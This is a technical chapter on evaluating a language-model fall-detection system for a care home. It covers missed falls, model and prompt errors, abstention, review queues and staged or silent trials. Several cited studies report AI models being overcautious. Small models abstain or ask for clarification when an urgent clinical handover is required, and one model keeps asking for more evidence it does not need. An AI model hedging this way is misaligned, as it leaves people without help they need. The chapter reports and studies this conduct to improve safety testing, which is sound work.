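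The language model raised no false alarms in 76 hours in one room, but the 95% upper bound on its rate is still 1.2 a day. At that rate, the care home's 64 rooms would produce about 75 false alarms a day, far more than the six its staff can handle. The evidence for the shorter prompt is even weaker, because the 73 sampled clips represent only about 14 hours, which by the same method gives an upper bound of about six false alarms a day for one room. With the shorter prompt, the model also called both deliberate lie-downs on the floor falls, a mistake it didn't make with the prompt in use.

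Nine visible falls are too few to measure sensitivity in the home. With 4 of 9 detected, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 79%. Adults much younger than the product's intended users staged all the falls. In the laboratory, the performers got up within seconds, and the model often misclassified this as a controlled movement. It detected 77% of falls when the person was still on the floor at the end of the window and 62% when they were already up. Residents who cannot get up might therefore be easier to detect, though their falls may also be slower and happen beside furniture. Junca and Junca did not measure how many falls the gate missed. They founded the company that makes the prototype, and the company paid for the study.

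### Before the model sees anything

The gate's misses matter because no later stage can correct them. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a gate that wakes a video model when successive frames differ enough. It calls gating "a decision not to look". A timeout limits how long the system can go without looking, but does not guarantee that it will catch any particular event. The paper advises against using such a gate where a miss is dangerous unless a separate channel is always on.

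In the thermal study, the prototype's gate produced no clip for two of the 17 staged falls that ended out of the camera's view, which gives a hint of how often the gate fails. The builder should also log every wake, because an hourly cap on reviews can discard a clip after the gate has worked. The prototype's cap held back 65 wakes.

When a system misses an event, it is easy to confuse a blocked view with a failure to recognise what was in view. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School near Nashville, where a conventional AI system was checking the cameras for guns. Musa reported for CNN that district officials blamed the student's distance from the cameras. The supplier's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible and that the system had not failed to recognise it. The system did detect police officers' guns when the officers arrived.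 The cause determines who has to fix the problem, since more cameras would help if the gun was hidden, but the model needs improving if it failed to recognise a visible gun. A supplier has an interest in blaming the view, so someone independent should review the footage.

Sound may give a model useful evidence when the view is blocked. Under an earlier prompt, the thermal system detected 10 of the 15 hidden falls when it had sound but only 5 when it did not. Where the bed hides the floor, adding a microphone may improve detection more than using a sharper camera.

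The third cause is a type of event that was missing when developers trained the model, wrote its prompt or set its thresholds. Overall recall can hide this, so the builder should calculate recall for each type of fall. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected none of the 24 falls from bed in the laboratory. Junca and Junca attribute this to resolution, because a person on the bed and a person on the floor below it differ by only a few rows of pixels. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked about an "upright person" collapsing, which excludes somebody who rolls out of bed. It also asked only about the collapse, and the model flagged none of the 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor, including some from a simulation of a person lying there for 20 minutes. Also asking whether anyone is on the floor now would give the system another chance to catch a fall it missed.

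High scores on a developer's own dataset don't rule out this problem. In *TAFALL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a thermal detector that caught 98.26% of more than 3,000 falls in three indoor settings and all 25 in a small bathroom test. But the headline result of their 27-day trial in four homes is a false alarm rate of 0.00126%, which doesn't measure missed falls. How many false alarms that rate implies depends on what counts as one decision. If the system decides once a minute, it implies one false alarm in about eight weeks. At 20 decisions a second, it implies about 22 wrong decisions a day, although many of them might belong to the same false alarm.

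### When the prompt is too cautious

The thermal system missed so many falls because of an instruction that a person who goes out of view, for instance behind furniture, has not fallen. Junca and Junca had written it for a low camera behind a bed, but the model also applied it to people lying along the edge of the picture, most of whom were still partly visible.

The model's explanations showed why it missed falls. Of 135 missed laboratory falls, it described 87 as deliberate movements such as crouching. In another 34, it declined to report a fall because the person had gone out of view, although in 28 of these its explanation described a fall. In the home, its explanations also described a fall in 16 of the 20 it missed. A builder can easily find such misses by searching the explanations of "no event" clips for words such as "collapses" or "drops".

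Junca and Junca suggest keeping such policies out of the prompt. The model would report where the person ended up and whether the landing was visible, and ordinary code would decide what to do. The code can use a different rule for each room, and the builder can test changes to it on stored answers without running the model again.

Vague prompts can also make a model cautious. Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether short surveillance clips showed anything abnormal. On one dataset, with most prompts, the model found fewer than 10% of the abnormal clips, though it was nearly always right when it flagged one. When they added a list of event types to look for, such as fighting and theft, recall on one-second clips rose from 4.69% to 39.60% with one prompt, while precision fell from 90% to 77%. Longer instructions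 did not reliably help.

The care home should therefore name the events it cares about, including falls from bed and slow slides from a chair. The test's list of events came from the datasets' creators, so the test could not show what happens to an unlisted event. The best combination of prompt and clip length still missed nearly half the abnormal clips.

A prompt that works with one model version may make the next too cautious. Given the same request, Gemini 3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash detected 86%, 80% and 69% of the held-out laboratory falls, and none of them flagged a window without a fall. A home that tracked only false alarms would therefore have missed the decline. Even with the same version and its randomness set to zero, two identical requests gave different verdicts on 4% of the laboratory windows, most of which were falls. Counting a window as a fall if either request flagged it raised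 detection across all six people from 67% to 72%, with no false alarms on the 499 non-fall windows, but doubled the number of requests.

### Confident errors and step-by-step reasoning

If the view is clear and the prompt is not the cause, the edge model may be confident in a wrong answer. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports that its edge model cleared three of the 298 test cases that needed a specialist for an eye disease, so the cloud model never received those three. The paper's safeguards include screening cleared patients again. That suits a slowly progressing disease better than a fall, because the patient's next eye test offers another chance to find the disease.

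The builder can test whether the edge model used the picture at all by hiding the fallen person in a missed clip and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the model made little use of that evidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a similar measure and finds wrong answers that models gave with high confidence while making little use of the image.

Asking a model to reason step by step might seem a natural cure, but it can make confident errors worse. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning’s Razor*, tested this on two text tasks: detecting unsafe messages and detecting answers that their source documents do not support. Each model judged every text directly and again after writing out its reasoning. The score was the probability it gave to the label. They then set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 1% of the harmless texts:

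| Model and task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained for safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Lynx 8B, unsupported answers | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, unsupported answers | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

Reasoning improved accuracy but lowered recall because the two are measured at different thresholds. For accuracy, a text is flagged when its score passes 50%. At that threshold, the safety model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate, which requires raising the threshold until most of those harmless texts fall below it. Reasoning had pushed many of their scores almost to 100%, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excluded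 most of the unsafe texts.

In one harmless request, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. Before the model began to reason, it gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. That probability rose to 99% as the model wrote about scams and vulnerable people. The average score across all the false positives rose in the same way.

The care home's cloud model has to work at a similarly strict threshold. With 520 escalated clips a day, a 1% false positive rate gives about five false alerts a day, close to the limit of six. The builder should compare cloud models by recall at that rate, not by accuracy, and test each one with and without reasoning.

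Reasoning can also improve recall. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B made few false positives when it reasoned, and its recall at the 1% limit was 70.6%, against 26.6% for direct answers. Averaging the scores from reasoning and direct answers worked better than using either alone. Across the six datasets of unsupported answers, the average gave QwQ-32B a recall of 58.0% and an accuracy of 86.0%. A cloud model could likewise give the probability of an event both before and after it reasons. The extra score takes little computation because the model only has to produce one label.

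The tests used text tasks and open models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in newer video models is unknown. Chegini and colleagues traced how reasoning increases false alarms but did not trace how it causes misses. However, the scores also clustered near zero, which suggests that an edge model that reasons could score a missed fall too low to escalate it.

### Blind spots that both models share

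Escalation cannot correct an error that the cloud model also makes. In one example from *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with 500 million parameters and another with 7 billion both counted two wheels in a picture that showed six.

*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how often small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make errors on the same questions, using 17,056 questions about images. For each pair of models, both were wrong on 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models made the same number of errors, each shared about half of its errors with the other. When both were wrong, the reason was the same in as many as 71% to 76% of cases, according to labels assigned by a third model.

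An overlap of this size would make escalation much less effective in the care home. The edge model misses about 73 falls a year. If the router somehow escalated all of them, a cloud model that missed 5% of them would leave about four undetected, but one that shared half the edge model's errors would leave about 36.

Using a second model from another developer should help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models more often make the same errors when they share a developer or base architecture. Adding more models from one family can do harm. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined the votes of 17 vision models, five from one family. On 2.5% of the questions, the vote was always wrong, although the best single model was right 79% of the time.

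Models from different developers can still make the same errors, because accurate models are also more likely to share errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* shows six cases in which three independently trained models gave the same confident wrong answer. These cases were chosen because the models shared the error, so they show that this happens but not how often. The home can measure how many misses its two models share by giving the cloud model every fall that the edge model is known to have missed.

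### Why random checks find so little

All these tests need examples of missed falls. The obvious way to find some is to watch a random sample of the clips that raised no alert, but this is slow. The home produces 7,918 such clips a day, containing an average of 0.2 missed falls, so someone who reviews 100 of them a day will find one roughly every 400 days, after about 1,300 hours of work.

Checking alerts is easier than checking silent clips (those that raised no alert), but it can't show how many falls the system missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of labels on flagged items can put a useful limit on what a filter missed. The labels on the alerts would be the same whether none of the silent clips showed a fall or all of them did. Somebody has to check silent clips, and the number to check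 grows in proportion to N₀/m, where N₀ is the number of silent clips and m is the number of misses to rule out.

If n random checks find nothing, the 95% upper bound on the number of misses is about 3N₀/n. Here, a reviewer who watched 100 clips a day for a year would have about a 40% chance of finding no falls. The reviewer could then conclude only that the system misses fewer than 0.65 falls a day. Since the system detects 1.8 falls a day, the edge model could still be missing more than a quarter of the falls that reach it.

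### Sampling by score

The reviewer can do better by looking where misses are more likely. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views goes to banned content. An existing model gives each item a risk score s. Leaving aside how often people viewed the item, its chance of selection is proportional to

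s^γ + ε,

where γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores and the small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in the draw. The estimate then divides each violation by its chance of selection, so favouring risky items does not bias the result. For the same number of labels, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Suppose that half the care home's missed falls are among the 400 silent clips with the highest scores each day. If the reviewer watches 80 of those and 20 of the rest, they will find a miss about every 49 days instead of every 400. But nearly all the misses they find will be near the threshold. Misses where the model was confident will still be hard to find, and each one found counts for 376 misses in the estimate, against 5 for a miss in the top group, so a single one can multiply the estimate. Dobi and colleagues saw the same problem in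 a simulation, where setting γ to 4 instead of 1 made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide.

A different detector can find some of the confident misses. The classifier that raised 14.2 false alarms a day raises too many to be used for alerts, but it flagged two thirds of the visible staged falls and only 11% of ordinary clips. If it does as well on the falls that the edge model misses, the clips it flags will contain about six times as many misses per clip as a random sample. It may also miss different falls from the edge model, because it was not built from a language model.

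The reviewers' own mistakes also matter when misses are this rare. If the true share of misses is θ, reviewers recognise a share r of them, and they wrongly label a share f of the other clips, the measured share is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

In a random sample of the silent clips, about 0.0025% contain a missed fall (θ). A reviewer who mistakes one uneventful clip in 10,000 for a fall would therefore report about four false alarms for every real miss, so a second person should check every reported miss. Pinterest uses a language model for most of its labels, which works because people regularly check a sample of them. Relying on a language model is riskier for the care home, because the model could miss the same falls as the edge model and so confirm its errors.

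### Staged falls, records and a second sensor

Sampling clips can never reveal a fall for which the gate did not wake. Other methods can, and some need far less reviewing:

| Method | Time to find one miss | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 100 clips a day | About 400 days | Gate misses |
| Sample by score, 100 clips a day | About 50 days | Gate misses and most confident errors |
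| Staged falls | An afternoon, if the fault is common | Kinds of fall that nobody thinks to stage |
| Incident records | As soon as staff record an unalerted fall | Falls that nobody records |
| Floor mats in 8 rooms | About 3 weeks | Falls that miss the mat |

Staged falls are the quickest test because their time and place are known. Nine visible falls in one afternoon were enough to expose a fault in the thermal system's prompt. Staff should include falls that the system is likely to miss, such as a slow slide to the floor, a fall from bed and a fall behind furniture, and repeat them for each camera position. These tests can find faults, but measuring the miss rate for real falls requires running the whole system on continuous data.

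Incident records cover real falls, but staff may not record them all. The US health department's inspector general examined falls that had caused a major injury and put a nursing home resident in hospital. Its report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025), found that American nursing homes had left 43% of these falls out of residents' assessments. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported them. The assessments feed into public ratings, which gives homes a reason to leave falls out. A home's internal log may be more complete.

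Matching alerts to records is also biased, because an alert often leads to a record. Suppose 100 residents fall, the system alerts staff to 73 of the falls, and staff record all 73 but only half of the other 27. Recall calculated from the records would be 84% instead of 73%. To reduce this bias, the home can also check hospital visits and unexplained bruises, which become known with or without an alert.

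A second sensor avoids both problems if it works on a different principle. The home could put pressure mats on the floor of eight rooms for a few weeks and save the recording whenever a mat detects a long, heavy load but the system hasn't raised an alert. If the gate misses one emergency in ten, as assumed earlier, the gate and the edge model together miss about 0.42 falls a day across the home. If the mats catch nine in ten of these, eight rooms would yield one missed fall about every three weeks, and all 64 rooms would yield one every two to three days. If each mat triggers five times a day for other reasons, the eight rooms would add 40 recordings a day, which would take 80 minutes to check. The mats don't depend on sound, a clear view or a language model, so they can catch falls that the rest of the system misses for any of the six reasons.

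## Finding out when the system abstains too much

The searches in the last section look for events that the system dismissed, but a resident can also go without help because the system abstained. Each abstention looks prudent in the log, so a builder trying to reduce silent misses can easily raise the abstention rate until most emergencies end up in the review queue.

### How abstaining does harm

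A long queue delays help and wears out the people who read it. If the router abstains on 400 average clips a day, a reviewer who opens them all will see an emergency about once every ten days. Nurses responded more slowly to monitor alarms after many had needed no action, and reviewers may well slow down too.

The abstention itself can also affect the reviewer's judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases. Software gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. The researchers compared decisions where that prediction was likely to mislead:

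| | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading prediction shown | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with the message "the model defers to you" | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that nothing was wrong, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The predictions they saw for other causes may also have distracted them. A care home reviewer with one clip and one question wouldn't have that distraction, so the effect there could be smaller.

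The cost rule assumed that reviewers are always right. If they missed 10% of events, the range of probabilities in which abstaining is best during an outage would shrink from 0.029–0.27% to 0.033–0.20%.

Abstentions also cluster in emergencies. Smoke, people running and failing sensors lower the edge model's confidence in many rooms at once, and the same clips overload the cloud service. Suppose that during a fire each of the 64 rooms produces a clip every two minutes for 15 minutes, and the router abstains on half of them. This adds 240 clips to the queue, which would take one reviewer eight hours to check.

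Driverless cars had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

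### High accuracy on the cases that remain

Leaving out abstentions can make a detector look more sensitive than it is. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* (Campo, Elie and colleagues, 2022) compared one watch's results with cardiologists' diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Of 100 patients with fibrillation, the watch detected 77, called 3 normal and labelled 20 "other" or "noise", which the researchers count as inconclusive. Its sensitivity is 96% if the inconclusive recordings are excluded and 77% if they count as misses. The watch gave an inconclusive label to only 4 of 113 patients with a normal heartbeat, so it was nearly six times as likely to give no clear answer when the patient had the condition.

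Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, found a similar problem with a different watch, worn by patients after a heart procedure. The watch was right 96% of the time when it reported fibrillation and 95% of the time when it reported a normal rhythm. But it reported neither for 31% of 1,093 recordings, and experts found fibrillation in 52% of those. It gave no result for more than a quarter of all the recordings that showed fibrillation. Patients chose which recordings to send and sent doubtful ones more often than normal ones, so these shares would probably differ across all the recordings they made. The watch left some recordings unclassified because the heart rate was fast, and 57% of those showed fibrillation.

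People can read most such recordings. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 studies, found that trained staff had difficulty with only 3%. Abstaining can therefore work well for heart recordings, as long as someone reads them.

The same arithmetic can hide most of a care home's emergencies. Here is an illustrative result for 50 days, with 400,000 clips and 100 emergencies:

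| Router's decision | Emergencies | Other clips |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 29 | 300 |
| Accept "no event" | 1 | 379,670 |
| Abstain | 70 | 19,930 |

A supplier could truthfully report 95% coverage, 99.9% accuracy on the clips that the system judged, 97% sensitivity on the emergencies among those clips and six false alarms a day, even though the system left 70% of all emergencies unjudged. A plot of error rate against coverage would not show this either, unless it included only the emergencies.

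What happens to the residents depends on the queue. If all the alerts arrive in time, and reviewers open and recognise a share q of the abstained emergencies in time, then

event recall = 0.29 + 0.70 × q.

That is 92% if q is 90%, 64% if q is 50%, and 29% if nobody reads the queue. To measure over-abstention, the builder should run saved and staged falls through the router and report the numbers of alerts, "no event" decisions, escalations and abstentions separately. The queue's log shows how long each clip waits before someone opens it, but measuring q requires a test with known events.

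### Hedging in place of an urgent handover

A language model can also choose a cautious-looking action when the case calls for an urgent one. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, from October 2026, tests this on 400 synthetic episodes of hospital and clinic work. One author wrote 40 scenarios by hand, and each appears in two wordings and five versions. The clean version contains all the necessary information. Of the other four, one leaves out a vital fact, one adds an outdated summary, one adds conflicting information, and one introduces a warning sign after the request.

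The model has to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. Escalating here means handing the case to a clinician at once, so the care home's nearest equivalent is an alert. Of the 320 episodes in the test set, 100 required such an urgent handover. The prompt included a checklist of risks and stated that missing a handover does more harm than making an unnecessary one. Five models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters gave these results:

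| Model | Right on clean episodes | Handover required: handed over | Asked for clarification | Abstained | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 10% | 70% | 12% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 54% | 10% | 2% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 68% | 29% | 0% | 3% |

The models missed between 32% and 97% of the required handovers, and high accuracy on clean episodes did not prevent this. Qwen3-1.7B mostly answered as if nothing were wrong. Llama asked a question in 70% of the urgent cases, and counting only wrong answers would have flagged just 8% of them. Gemma was right in 97% of episodes with a missing fact but in only 53% of clean ones, which is consistent with asking for more information whether or not it needs any.

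The models' written reasons often described the danger. In one episode, staff wanted to give a patient potassium because of a low morning reading, but a newer result was high and came with a note that the sample might be damaged. Gemma correctly described the risk in its stated reason but abstained with a confidence of 0.95. As with the thermal camera's missed falls, a builder can find such cases by searching the stated reasons for words that describe an emergency.

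The safety checklist did not reliably help. Compared with a neutral prompt, it raised the share of required handovers that Qwen3.5-9B made from 52% to 68%. It lowered Gemma's share from 64% to 52% because Gemma asked for clarification instead. The researchers also tuned a rule that used only stated confidence, but the best version left every model's decisions unchanged.

They then built a simple controller that computes a risk score

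R = w₁(1 − confidence) + w₂C + w₃M + w₄H,

where C, M and H are 1 if a text search finds signs of conflict, missing information or high risk, and 0 otherwise. Above an upper threshold, the controller hands the case over whatever the model chose. Between the two thresholds, it changes an answer to a request for clarification. They set the weights and thresholds on 80 separate episodes, counting a missed handover as five times as bad as an unnecessary one.

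The controller cut missed handovers to between 12% and 24%, but it also handed over 7% to 17% of the cases that did not require it. Even at 7%, the care home would have more than 500 false alerts a day. Rules without the confidence term did as well or better for every model. If missed and unnecessary handovers counted equally, the controller made the overall result slightly worse for two of the five models.

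Its text searches were also unreliable. Each one detected all ten phrases it was built to find but none of ten paraphrases. Replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", or "not stated" with "unspecified", was enough to cause a miss. One search wrongly reported a numb arm because it matched letters inside the words "pharmacy, lot number". The researchers chose the paraphrases to avoid the search terms, so on ordinary clinical text the searches would probably find some but not all of the relevant phrases. A care home that searches its model's descriptions for "fall" should test the search on "slid down", "on the floor" and any other wording the model uses for a fall.

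The same author decided the correct action for every episode, and no clinician checked those decisions, so the figures measure agreement with one person's policy. When the researchers excluded episodes with more than one acceptable action, the controller no longer improved the result for Qwen3.5-9B. The test episodes also come from only 32 separate scenarios. These limitations cast little doubt on the finding that several small models hedge when a case is urgent, but the exact percentages would change if someone else decided the correct actions.

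Larger models can hedge too. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic patient records, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and were not told how much evidence remained. When all the evidence was revealed, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT 5.6 Terra. In the care home, a model that behaved this way would often request another clip of a room it had already seen clearly.

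They also ran the Qwen model on the same 200 records with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain. Adding the options to ask and defer led to 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only 2 fewer wrong ones. The comparison does not show which cases the model should have deferred, because the records are not labelled with that information. The test is still useful for builders, who can run the router on known events with and without an option to abstain and count how many right verdicts are lost for each wrong one prevented.

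### Two fault-diagnosis systems that abstain

Two systems that diagnose computer faults show how much the results of abstention can vary. Neither uses a language model to make its decisions, but both must choose between acting on weak evidence and passing the case on.

*An Uncertainty-Aware Resilience Micro-Agent for Causal Observability in the Computing Continuum* (De Silva, Lapkovskis and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, which repairs faults on small devices, such as one that streams video. AURORA repairs a fault only if two checks pass. The most likely cause must have a probability of at least 70%, or as little as 50% when several things go wrong at once. A second score must stay below a limit, and it rises if the repair seems unlikely to work or would greatly change the model's estimates for the rest of the device. If either check fails, AURORA abstains and sends its data to a larger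 computer nearby.

De Silva and colleagues simulated 10,002 faults for each of three systems:

| | Fault repaired | Harmful action | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 46.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Same kind of model, without the checks | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AURORA | 34.1% | 0% | 65.9% |

All 3,411 of AURORA's repairs were correct, but it had the lowest repair rate of the three. It repaired every network fault but abstained on every processor fault and about 98% of memory faults, so its perfect precision comes almost entirely from network faults. The model without the checks repaired exactly two thirds of the faults, apparently including the memory faults. If so, AURORA could have made a correct repair in about half of the cases where it abstained.

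The zero in the middle column is also weaker evidence than it looks. De Silva and colleagues set the limit for the second check at the boundary between safe and unsafe faults in their simulation, so the test partly repeats the tuning. They also report a "repair accuracy" of 62.0%. This measure gives an abstention 0.6 points if the fault was repairable and 0.25 if it was not, so a system that abstained on every fault would score 48% without repairing anything, well above the 26.2% for the fixed rules. Nobody tested the larger computer that was supposed to handle the other two thirds of the faults.

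*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which has a much better record. When a customer's service fails in one of Microsoft's data centres, CoreSec works out which cable or switch caused the failure. It has processed more than 700,000 incidents in three years. Each source of evidence has a fixed role. Some can settle a case alone, while others force CoreSec to abstain if they are missing. CoreSec repeats its analysis every five minutes for up to sixteen minutes, so many early abstentions become diagnoses as more data arrives.

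If the evidence remains unclear, CoreSec blocks automatic repairs and sends the case to the engineer on call. The message lists which sources had no recent data, which parts of the network showed partial signs of trouble, and when each source last reported. Engineers told Gaikwad and Pandey that they preferred this to a confident wrong answer, which could take them twenty minutes to disprove. According to internal reviews, abstention cut wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%.

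That figure doesn't come from a clean comparison. The earlier system never abstained, but it also combined evidence differently, and Gaikwad and Pandey argue that the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The engineers who later judged each diagnosis could see CoreSec's answer first, which may have influenced them. But wrong diagnoses fell from about 20% to under 1%, which is probably too large a drop for that influence to explain.

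CoreSec differs from AURORA in several ways. CoreSec's abstentions go to a person on duty who has the information needed to start work. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention as a failure to find the cause, whereas De Silva and colleagues award points for abstaining. Treating abstentions as failures gave the CoreSec team a reason to study them. About 60% came from missing data and 39% from conflicting evidence. By adding new sources, the team reduced the abstention rate from 10% to 1.5%. At the average number of incidents, that means about 10 abstentions a day instead of 65, across more than 60 regions.

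For a care home, the most important difference is that CoreSec runs only after another system has raised an alert. When it abstains, people don't know the cause, but they already know that something is wrong. In the care home, however, a clip on which the router abstains may be the only sign of a fall. CoreSec can even safely abstain on everything during a catastrophic failure, because other tools make the failure obvious. A home that wants to copy this approach needs its own independent signal, such as a fire alarm or a call button.

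### Rules for abstained cases

The router should record a reason for every abstention, chosen by ordinary code from a short list. Reasons written by a language model can be wrong, and staff can't easily count them. A reason also determines who can help, because a reviewer can't repair a camera. The following rules are illustrative:

| Reason | Owner | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
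| Something blocks the view | Reviewer, who phones the carer | 3 minutes | Alert |
| The two models disagree | Reviewer | 3 minutes | Alert |
| The cloud did not answer | Reviewer | 3 minutes | Send again, then alert if still doubtful |
| No usable picture or sound | Carer on duty, then maintenance | 10 minutes | Fault alarm |

Each entry needs a named person on every shift. Keeping a reviewer on duty round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time posts, so small homes may have to share a reviewer. A home that can't pay for even a shared reviewer should not let its router abstain.

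Turning unread clips into alerts stops them from waiting indefinitely, but it uses up the alert budget. If the router abstains on 200 clips a day and reviewers miss the deadline for 5% of them, carers get ten extra alerts a day, more than the six false alarms they can handle. To keep the extra alerts to two a day, reviewers would have to open 99% of the clips in time. Reviewers may also start to clear clips without watching them as the deadline approaches, so the log should record how long each clip played.

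Under the earlier cost rule, the conversion is worthwhile only if more than about one expired clip in 1,000 shows an emergency. When an emergency is less likely than that, the software can first record the room again and repeat the analysis. When smartwatch patients in the trial by Ahluwalia and colleagues repeated a recording on the same day, the new recording produced a verdict 69% of the time. A second clip may work less well in a bedroom, since the bed will still block the view. If the clip then goes into storage, its label should read "not reviewed", never "no event".

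An abstention budget keeps the queue within what the reviewers can handle. At 4% of clips, or 320 a day, a single reviewer would be busy 44% of the time, which leaves some room for a surge. The home also needs a separate limit for known events, such as abstaining on at most 10% of staged falls, because the router in the 50-day example would come close to meeting the 4% limit while abstaining on most emergencies. Both limits force the router to decide more cases on weak evidence, which means more false alerts or more silent misses. If the system exceeds a limit, the builder should revise the thresholds or repair the sensors. The software should not enforce the limits clip by clip, because on the worst night it would then have to accept undecided clips as "no event".

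Repeated abstention should also trigger a fault alarm. If the router normally abstained on 5% of clips, and each abstention were independent, five in a row from the same room would occur by chance less than once a year in the whole home. Such a run usually means that a towel is covering the camera or a sensor is failing, and someone should check the room. Each room produces a clip about every 12 minutes on average, so five clips take about an hour to arrive, and longer at night. A regular test picture would reveal the fault sooner. The alarm would add a few maintenance visits, some of them to rooms where a resident has only moved a wardrobe.

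Abstentions in many rooms at once need a faster response. If ten rooms produce undecided clips within five minutes, the system should ring the handset once with a list of the rooms, instead of leaving ten clips in the queue. A failed network switch would trigger the same alert as a fire, but staff need to know about either.

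## Testing the whole system on continuous data

The searches above look for one kind of fault at a time. Before a home relies on the system, the builder also has to run the whole system continuously for days, on recordings in which nobody has marked the falls. A sensible plan has four stages: replay recordings, stage some events, run the system silently beside current practice, and then launch it under close watch. The later stages cost more and put residents at more risk, so the home should write down the targets for moving to the next stage before the first results arrive.

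### The four stages

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of continuous recordings | False alarms per day, escalation and abstention rates | Live delays, or how staff respond |
| Staged events | Whether each kind of fall makes a handset ring, and how soon | Recall on real falls |
| Silent trial | Delays and faults under live load, and falls flagged before staff find them | Whether alerts help anyone |
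| Monitored launch | Whether help arrives sooner | What caused a change, unless there is a comparison group |

The builder replays whole days of recordings at normal speed through the wake gate, both models and the router. Uneventful days are enough to measure the false-alarm rate. If the system averages six false alarms a day, a week of recordings from the whole home will produce about 42, which puts the true rate between about 4.3 and 8.1 a day.

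If the builder saves both models' verdicts on every clip, one replay can test hundreds of thresholds. Chatrath and colleagues point out that this works only if the router's decision doesn't change what happens next. A recording can't show how a resident would have answered "Are you okay?", so a policy that asks the question needs a live test or a simulation. Chatrath and colleagues also freeze the chosen policy before testing it on held-out cases. If it fails, they don't use those cases to adjust it, and a revised policy must be tested on new cases.

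Staged falls test the whole system, from the bedroom floor to the handset, and Junca and Junca found a faulty prompt with only a few of them. But results on staged falls can be far too optimistic. In *OmniFall* (2025), a video model trained on one set of staged falls had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 100 on other falls from that set and 58.8 on real-world video. The score of a model trained on another set dropped from 72.9 to 16.9. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, had already reported that detectors developed on simulated falls do poorly on real ones. A general language model may never have trained on staged falls, but tuning its prompt and thresholds on them carries a similar risk.

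Staged tests also miss unusual causes of false alarms. Li and colleagues recorded with their thermal fall detector for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities. One false alarm occurred because a backpack hid the heat of the wearer's torso. Another occurred because the detector mistook a warm patch of bed for a person who had just left the room.

### Running silently beside current practice

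In a silent trial, a frozen version of the system runs on live data in the place where it will work, and staff don't see its output. *STEP* (2026) describes software for running such trials in pathology. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends running systems silently to measure delay, missing data and coverage. It also recommends reporting how many events the model flags before staff recognise them, and how much earlier it flags them.

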